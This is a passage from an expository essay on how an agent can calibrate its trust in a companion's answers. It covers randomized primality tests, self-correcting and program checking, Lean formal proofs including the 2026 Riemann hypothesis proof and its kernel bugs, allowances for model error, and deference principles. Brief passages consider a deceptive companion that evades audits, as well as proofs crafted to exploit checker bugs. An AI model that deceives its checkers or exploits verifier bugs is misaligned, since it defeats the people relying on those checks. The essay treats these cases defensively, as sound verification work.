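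Probabilities also allow a kind of trust in one's own axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for every number n it proves that no proof shorter than n symbols ends in "0 = 1", since there are only finitely many such proofs to check. An efficient program can list these statements, so by Garrabrant and colleagues' result on infinite sequences of provable statements, a logical inductor's probability for the nth statement approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor doesn't have to prove that the axioms are consistent. But the result holds only in the long run, so it doesn't give the agent the guarantee about its next question that it sought from a proof.

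### Random checks on a particular number

Some questions allow tests whose reliability doesn't depend on how closely the question resembles earlier ones. The best-known example is the primality test that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and choose a number a at random from 1 to n − 1. Calculate the remainder when a^d is divided by n. Then square the remainder and reduce it again, up to s − 1 times. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. Rabin proved that an odd composite n passes this test for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. The probability that it passes with ten independently chosen values of a is therefore at most 4^−10, which is less than one in a million.

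This bound holds for the specific number the agent is asking about, because n is fixed and only a is chosen at random. The error rate of the dealer's scratch test, by contrast, was an average over glass stones, so an unusual piece of glass might pass every time.

It is tempting to conclude that a number that has passed ten checks has less than a one in a million chance of being composite. Gaifman corrects this mistake. The figure 4^−10 limits the probability of passing if the number is composite, and to get the probability that the number is composite after it has passed, you also need a base rate. Suppose the probability that n is prime was 1/1000 beforehand. A prime always passes, so Bayes' rule gives

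$$P(\text{prime} \mid \text{ten passes}) \ge \frac{\tfrac{1}{1000}}{\tfrac{1}{1000} + \tfrac{999}{1000} \times 4^{-10}} \approx 0.99905$$

This is slightly above 1 − 2^−10, so the chance that the number is composite could be nearly 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times the figure from the mistaken argument.

The base rate still depends on a reference class, but the choice of class soon stops mattering. For a number the size of 2^67 − 1, the two base rates mentioned earlier were 1 in 46 and roughly 1 in 5. After ten passes, the first gives odds of at least 23,000 to 1 in favor of a prime, and the second gives at least 260,000 to 1. Ten more passes would multiply both odds by at least another million.

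The number 2^67 − 1 would almost certainly fail its first check. Given its factors, one can calculate that only 727,218 of the roughly 1.5 × 10^20 choices of a let it pass, or about 1 in 200 trillion. A check takes about 130 multiplications of 21-digit numbers, each followed by a division. This is tedious but possible by hand, so Mersenne could have done it if anyone had known the test.

One of those 727,218 choices is 2. Every number of the form 2^p − 1, with p an odd prime, passes the check for a = 2 whether or not it is prime. Two people who always used 2 would both mistake every composite number of this form for a prime. A longer fixed list can also fail, since François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number in 1995 that passes for every prime below 307. An agent that has its companion run the checks should therefore choose the random numbers itself.

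### Self-correction

An agent can also audit randomly chosen questions. Suppose the companion is a program that calculates some function f, and the agent checks its answers on 459 inputs drawn at random from the whole range of inputs. If the program were wrong on more than 1% of the range, the probability of finding no mistakes would be less than 1%. Finding none is therefore evidence of a low overall error rate, but the program may still be wrong on the one input x that the agent cares about. Asking about x repeatedly won't help if the program gives the same wrong answer every time.

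Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way around this for functions with a suitable structure. Suppose f multiplies x by 37 and takes the remainder after division by 101. This function is *linear*, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), where all sums are remainders after division by 101. To find f(x), the agent picks a random r, asks the companion for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

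$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

For example, let x be 5 and r be 60. The companion answers 82 for f(65) and 99 for f(60). The difference is −17, and adding 101 gives 84, which is the remainder when 5 × 37 is divided by 101. The agent has obtained f(5) without asking for it, so it doesn't matter if the companion fails on the input 5.

Suppose the companion is wrong on 1% of inputs. Because r is random, so is x + r, and each question has a 1% chance of landing on a bad input. The chance that at least one of the two does is at most 2%, whichever x the agent started with. If the agent repeats this 11 times with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer, the answer is wrong only if at least six trials fail:

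$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{11-k} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is about 3 in 100 million, at a cost of 22 questions.

This addresses the reference class problem. The agent replaces x with questions drawn from the same range and in the same way as the ones it audited, so it doesn't have to judge whether x resembles them. But it has to know that the correct answers obey the linear rule. The companion's error rate must also be below 25%, since above that a single trial could fail more than half the time.

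The companion's answers also must not depend on earlier questions. A program that answered correctly during the audits could later detect the pairs and add 1 to the first answer in each. Every trial would then give f(x) + 1, and all 11 would agree on the wrong answer. Restarting the program from the same state before each question, including during audits, prevents this by erasing its memory of earlier questions.

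The agent may not need hundreds of audits. It can pick random pairs x and y and check whether the companion's answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that passes for nearly all pairs must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs. That function could still be the wrong one, since a program that always multiplied by 38 would pass every time. So the agent also has to compare one self-corrected value, such as f(1), with the known answer, 37.

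Methods like the one for multiplication by 37 also work for some very hard problems. One is calculating the permanent, a number computed from a square table. The permanent can count, for example, the ways to assign ten workers to ten jobs so that each gets a job they are qualified for, and all known methods of calculating it become extremely slow for large tables. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that, if one works with remainders after division by a large enough prime, the permanent of any table can be calculated from those of several random tables. For a ten-by-ten table each trial takes 11 questions, so a companion that is wrong on 1% of tables gives a wrong result in at most 11% of trials, and repetition can reduce this too. Most questions have no known structure of this kind; for example, nobody can find out whether a particular draft proof has a gap by asking about random drafts.

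### Checking a single answer

Blum and Sampath Kannan studied *program checking*, which tests a program's answer to one question without assuming that the program is usually right. In one of their examples, the companion is given two networks of points joined by lines, G and H, and says that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The agent secretly tosses a coin, randomly relabels G or H depending on the result, and asks whether the relabeled network matches G.

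If the companion is always right about such networks and G and H differ, it will say yes exactly when the agent relabeled G. If G and H are the same, the relabeled network contains no information about the coin, so the companion has an even chance of giving the expected answer. Its chance of giving the expected answer in all of 20 rounds is then less than one in a million.

Here the bound holds even if the companion remembers every earlier question and tries to deceive, as long as it can't see the coin. However, an unexpected answer shows only that the companion has made a mistake somewhere, and its original verdict on G and H may still be correct.

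### Certificates and the Riemann hypothesis

Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 made all such testing unnecessary. They are a *certificate*, information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that the number is composite without knowing anything about Cole.

A *formal proof* is a certificate for a theorem. It is a proof that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a popular language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. An agent that checks a formal proof is like Weaver's machine when it fetches the assistant's proof. The agent doesn't need to certify the companion, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

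On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than any person could check by reading.

Other people checked the proof by computer within about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently of the official kernel, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and a newer checker called con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers returned no result because they couldn't handle one construction in the proof.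 Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks on other computers that also found no errors. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof, which a fault in one computer could not explain.

Agreement between separately written checkers is good evidence against a programming mistake in any one of them, but they can still accept the same false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it got through because of two unrelated bugs, one in each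 checker. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

On July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI specialized in cybersecurity had helped find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

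The Collatz case also shows why you can't always multiply two checkers' error rates. If each wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a million and their bugs are unrelated, both should accept a given flawed proof about once in a trillion, provided nobody chose the proof for its ability to pass. The Collatz disproof exploited the spot that the kernel failed to inspect, with an expression that the old nanoda failed to reject. Someone who searches for a flawed proof that both checkers will accept can find one, however rare such proofs are. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, but a good safeguard shouldn't depend on AIs behaving this way.

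Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote a checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which it is all true (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself. The compiler that turns the program into machine instructions could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same method. A compiler bug that affected one checker would be very unlikely to affect the other. Both accepted the Riemann proof.

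The consistency proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's theorem Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Agreement among checkers doesn't protect us if the shared axioms contradict each other, since even a perfect checker would then accept proofs of false statements. Few mathematicians worry about this, but their confidence comes from long experience with the axioms.

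A much more practical question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because every checker will correctly accept its proof. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

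For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is small. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. It says that every point where a function called zeta equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. But no proof checker can confirm that Mathlib's definition of zeta matches what mathematicians mean by it. The evidence for that comes from people reading the definition and from what else they can prove with it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that developed the theory of zeta and related functions and used it to prove a classic theorem about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that work.

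A formal proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written argument published with it. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is then true, but someone who wants to reuse the written argument elsewhere can't assume it is sound.

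People can also be sure that a theorem is true long before they understand why. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of AI models. The November 22 version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove and on results taken from the Lean files.

A certificate for one answer also provides little evidence about the companion's uncertified answers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% had some Lean code. As Xena notes, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

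## Limits on confidence and when to pay for a check

For most questions, the agent will have neither a certificate nor a structure that allows random tests. It must decide how confident to be in the agreed answer, and then whether to act on it or check it fully first. The calculated confidence can be very high, but the calculation itself may be wrong.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

In the earlier case where the agent's cross-check came out as expected and the companion agreed, Boole's formula made the answer about 99.9% probable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of the claim given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the claim and A is "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

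$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Allowing for a flawed argument also lowers very high probabilities.

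Say the agent thinks its model has a 5% chance of failing on this question, perhaps because both reasoners relied on the same faulty table, and that agreed verdicts are only 70% accurate when it fails. Its confidence should then be

$$0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.7 \approx 0.984$$

The chance of error has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000, and 15 of those 16 come from the possibility that the model has failed. Even if the model had given 100%, the agent's confidence could not exceed 0.985. More agreement of the same kind can therefore raise that confidence very little, much as a shared fault limits how much evidence a unanimous group can provide.

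The 5% is a judgment, but it can be an informed one. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For arithmetic, studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1–2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. If our agent were 99% confident of its general assumptions, 97% confident that it had applied them properly and 99% confident of its arithmetic, the product would be about 95%.

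An estimate that comes straight from audits already reflects any failures on questions like the audited ones, so the agent shouldn't apply the full allowance to it. Laplace's figure of 0.968 needs a further reduction only for ways the new question may differ from the audited ones.

### Whether the allowance starts a regress

The 5% and the 70% could also be wrong, which seems to require a second allowance, then a third. Hume argued similarly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that repeated doubts about one's own judgment would eventually leave no belief at all. If the agent kept applying the same correction, its confidence would fall from 0.984 to 0.970 and keep falling toward 0.7.

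The second correction is a mistake, though. It assumes that if the 5% is wrong, the agreed answer is only 70% likely to be correct. But the 5% might be too high as well as too low. If the true chance of failure is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, so the agent's confidence should still be 0.984. If the agent has a reason to think that 5% is too low, it should raise the figure, but only once.

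Ord and colleagues consider the same objection to their own paper, which might also contain an error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes roughly one in ten million instead of one in a million. Even with that much doubt about their method, the risk is still a hundred times the report's figure.

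They also argue that the exercise isn't hopeless just because the possibility of error never disappears. A second argument can shrink that possibility if the two don't fail together. In 2008 physicists argued that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless because they would quickly evaporate. They added that if this was wrong, the black holes would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if this was wrong too, the survival of dense stars ruled out any that could consume the earth quickly. Our agent could also look for separate grounds for its answer. If these also supported a confidence of at least 0.999 and had an independent 5% chance of failing, both arguments would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the agent's confidence could rise to about 0.998.

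### When a full check is worth its cost

Let c be the agent's confidence, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and K the cost of a full check. If a check would reveal any error in time to avoid the loss, the agent should pay for one when

$$(1 - c) \times L > K$$

If a wrong answer loses 1,000 and a check costs 10, a confidence of 0.984 gives an expected loss of 16, so the agent should check. A confidence of 0.999 gives an expected loss of 1, so it shouldn't. The agent would make the wrong decision if it took its model's figure at face value.

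At these stakes, the agent can skip the check only if its confidence is above 0.99. No result within the model can raise its confidence above 0.985. The assumed accuracy of agreed verdicts when the model fails matters more. If it were 90% instead of 70%, the agent's confidence would be 0.994 and it could act without checking. Doubts about the allowance have less effect, because the agent would have to be about 40% confident that the allowance was misconceived, and that 0.999 was right, before its decision changed.

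Checking the model may cost less than checking the answer. Suppose the agent can pay 1 to find out whether the model has failed, for example by asking whether the companion used the same table. If the model is sound, the agent acts on the answer with an expected loss of 1. If the model has failed, the agent pays 10 for the full check.

| What the agent does | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Acts on the agreed answer | 16 |
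| Runs the full check | 10 |
| Investigates the model, then runs the full check only if the model has failed | 2.45 |

A real check may miss some errors. If it caught 80% of all errors, it would save about 12.8 here, which is still more than its cost of 10. It would not be worth that cost if it caught only half, because it would then save about 8.

### Errors in a long chain

An agent often builds a conclusion from many agreed verdicts, as in a long calculation where each step uses the last. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps, each correct with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the probability that all of them are correct is

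$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For 99% confidence in the whole chain, the agent would need about 99.99% confidence in each step. Ord and colleagues apply this to a 1999 paper on whether a particle accelerator could turn the earth into a form of matter called strange matter. The paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw, over a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which no one noticed until the accelerator had been running for five years. It treated the survival of the earth and other bodies through natural collisions of the same kind as evidence of safety, but observers will find that their own planet has survived however dangerous such collisions are.

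A chain of agreed verdicts may be safer when errors are not independent. Suppose each of 100 agreed verdicts has a 0.984 probability of being correct, calculated as above. If the model at each step fails independently of the others, the whole chain is correct only about 20% of the time. If all the steps rely on one model that either works throughout or fails throughout, the whole chain is correct about 86% of the time. A shared fault makes agreement on a single question less valuable, but it also concentrates errors in fewer chains.

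The decision rule can mislead an agent that applies it to one step at a time. Suppose each of the 100 steps has a 0.99 chance of being correct, a mistake in any of them would cost 2,000, checking a step costs 10, and the agent can correct any mistake it finds. Checking a single step saves only about 7 on average, less than the check costs, because the chain will probably fail elsewhere. Checking every step costs 1,000 and saves about 1,270 on average, so the agent should compare plans for the whole chain.

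### Total evidence and the cost of deciding

Under a standard rule, people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. For a limited reasoner, it isn't obvious what counts as available. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, and in a sense they were available to Mersenne. Gaifman restricted the rule to evidence whose bearing on the question the reasoner can work out with its resources. Under this version, the agent may leave a long computation undone, but it may not ignore something it can easily see, such as the companion running out of time.

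Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of personal probability, recognized in 1967 that the effort of computing causes trouble for it. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Counting the effort as a cost, as the decision rule above does, leads to a regress, because working out whether a calculation is worth doing is another calculation with its own cost, and so on. Savage suspected that any theory that took the effort of thinking into account would run into paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

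In practice, the agent can stop this regress by adopting a simple rule without first proving that it is the best. Once the agent has the estimates, the rule above takes one subtraction and one multiplication. If the loss is smaller than the cost of a check, the agent doesn't need the estimates. The agent can judge the rule by its results over many questions and change it if they are poor. This doesn't refute Savage, because the agent may still have spent too much or too little effort choosing the rule.

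### Full deference and Trust

The agent could also save effort by handing the decision to someone better placed. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to have any decision made using the expert's opinions rather than your own.

The traditional account of deference asks for more. Under a principle called *Reflection*, if you learn that the expert's confidence in a claim is exactly t, yours should become t:

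$$P(X \mid \text{the expert's confidence in } X \text{ is } t) = t$$

The "expert" can be another person or the degree of confidence that your own evidence supports. You may be unsure what that degree is, just as our agent may be unsure whether its evidence supports 0.999.

Dorst shows in *Evidence* that Reflection rules out such doubts. Suppose you and Imani have the same evidence, and one of you, the expert, has responded to it correctly. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you are 50% confident that she is. Now you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Reflection implies that you should stay at 50%. But Imani is at 100%, so you must be the expert, and your confidence that she is should drop to zero. More generally, anyone who satisfies Reflection must be certain that a rational person in their position would have no doubt about what the evidence supports.

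Dorst proposes a weaker principle called *Trust*, which uses a minimum instead of an exact figure:

$$P(X \mid \text{the expert's confidence in } X \text{ is at least } t) \ge t$$

The full version requires the same after you learn any further fact. In the example, if you learn that the expert is at least 70% confident that Imani is the expert, you can infer that she is, so your confidence rises to 100%, which Trust allows.

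Trust still limits how far self-doubt can lower your confidence. If you should be 90% confident that your evidence supports at least 90% confidence in a claim, you should be at least 81% confident in it. Our agent is 95% confident that its evidence supports 0.999, so its confidence should be at least 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, which is the first term of the earlier sum. The rest of the sum brings the agent to 0.984, because it expects agreed verdicts to be right fairly often even when the model fails.

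A principle weaker than Trust would allow absurd cases. Suppose Sybil and Phan know that one of them has responded correctly to their shared evidence, and each is 90% confident that it is the other. Whichever of them responded correctly, the evidence supports 90% confidence in the wrong person, so anyone who bets accordingly is sure to lose. Trust rules this case out, but a popular repair of Reflection permits it because that repair depends only on what the expert would think after learning who the expert is.

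Trust is connected to decisions through I. J. Good's 1967 argument that it is always worth using evidence when doing so takes no resources. Dorst proves that this holds for a person who is unsure what their evidence supports only if they satisfy Trust. He conjectured that Trust was also enough. Dorst and colleagues found that it is not enough in every case, and strengthened it to cover the expert's estimates of any quantity, such as inches of rain, as well as probabilities. The stronger condition, *Total Trust*, holds exactly when you would prefer to have any decision made for you using the expert's opinions. But Dorst's argument deliberately sets aside the resources needed to use the evidence, including computation, so it doesn't remove Savage's difficulty.

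These models also give every logical truth a probability of 1, so they don't strictly apply to an agent that is unsure whether a number is prime. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a similar result that does apply to such an agent. In the long run, if a logical inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above p, then on that supposition its present probability for the statement is at least about p. The threshold has to be slightly blurred because a statement can mean "my later self will give this statement a probability of at most p". If the later probability is above p, that statement is false, so a reasoner that knows this exactly should reject the statement instead of trusting its later self.

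### Trusting a companion on some questions only

People usually defer to an expert on some subjects and not others. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose confidence in rain is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. When she is certain of rain, it rains. When she is at 75%, you think the chance is only 70%. She is at 75% five times as often as she is at 100%, so if you learn only that she is at 75% or more, you should be exactly 75% confident:

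$$\frac{5 \times 0.70 + 1 \times 1.00}{6} = 0.75$$

You trust Alice about rain, although you don't adopt her exact figure. If you had to choose before hearing her forecast, you would rather let her decide any bet about rain than rely on your own starting opinion. You would do even better to hear the forecast, correct it to 70% and decide for yourself.

An agent can treat a companion in the same way. If the answer is always yes when the companion is 60% confident and always no when it is 40% confident, the agent should become certain, even though the companion is not. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a related proposal, that users should add an AI's output to their own reasons instead of letting it replace them. This makes sense when the user knows something the system has left out, but otherwise it counts the same reasons twice.

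### Nesov's unreliable calculator

A verdict can justify high confidence and still be the wrong basis for some choices. In an example from Vladimir Nesov, you take a test where you must say whether a complicated formula Q gives an even number. You have no idea, so you type Q into a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", and you become 99% confident that Q is even. Omega, a trustworthy and all-powerful being, then asks you to imagine that the calculator had displayed "odd" for the same formula. In that case, Omega would have written on your answer sheet whatever answer you choose now. Which answer should you choose?

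The natural answer is "even". Q is the same formula in both cases, and you are 99% sure it is even, so if the calculator had displayed "odd", it would almost certainly have been wrong.

But consider the possibilities as they stood before you read the display:

| Correct answer | Display | Probability beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 49.5% |
| Even | "odd" | 0.5% |
| Odd | "odd" | 49.5% |
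| Odd | "even" | 0.5% |

When the display shows "odd", the correct answer is odd 99 times out of 100. A plan to write whatever the display shows is right 99% of the time, while a plan to always write "even" is right only half the time. Nesov therefore favors "odd". Philosophers and computer scientists call this approach *updateless*, because it means choosing a plan for every possible observation using the probabilities from before any of them.

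Some readers reached other answers. One argued that the two options tie. If Q is even (99% likely), the calculator had a 1% chance of displaying "odd", and if Q is odd (1% likely), it had a 99% chance, so the products are equal. This argument mixes the two approaches, since the first figure in each product takes the display into account and the second ignores it. Another reader treated Omega's "odd" as a second reading, which would cancel the first and leave you 50% confident that Q is even. That would be right if Omega had run the calculator again and reported the result, but Omega only describes something that didn't happen.

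The first two answers fit different aims. If you want to know whether Q is even, the display justifies 99% confidence, and Omega doesn't change that. If you are choosing a plan and still care about its results under either display as much as you did before you saw the display, "odd" is right. Nesov extends this to proofs, arguing that even if you had established that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion times, you should still choose "odd" for a case in which your only evidence was a calculator that is right 90% of the time and displayed "odd".

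For ordinary decisions the two approaches agree, because what the agent does after hearing one verdict has no effect on what happens after another. They can differ when the agent writes a general procedure for using its companion. Suppose both are 90% reliable with independent errors and even starting odds, and both have just said yes. The agent is 98.8% confident and can correctly conclude that if the companion had said no, it would almost certainly have been mistaken. The agent should not turn this into a rule of ignoring the companion's disagreement. If a wrong answer loses 500 and a check costs 10, acting on its own answer after a disagreement would seem to carry an expected loss of about 6, less than the cost of the check. But when the two actually disagree, each answer is 50% probable and the expected loss is 250, so the agent should pay for the check.
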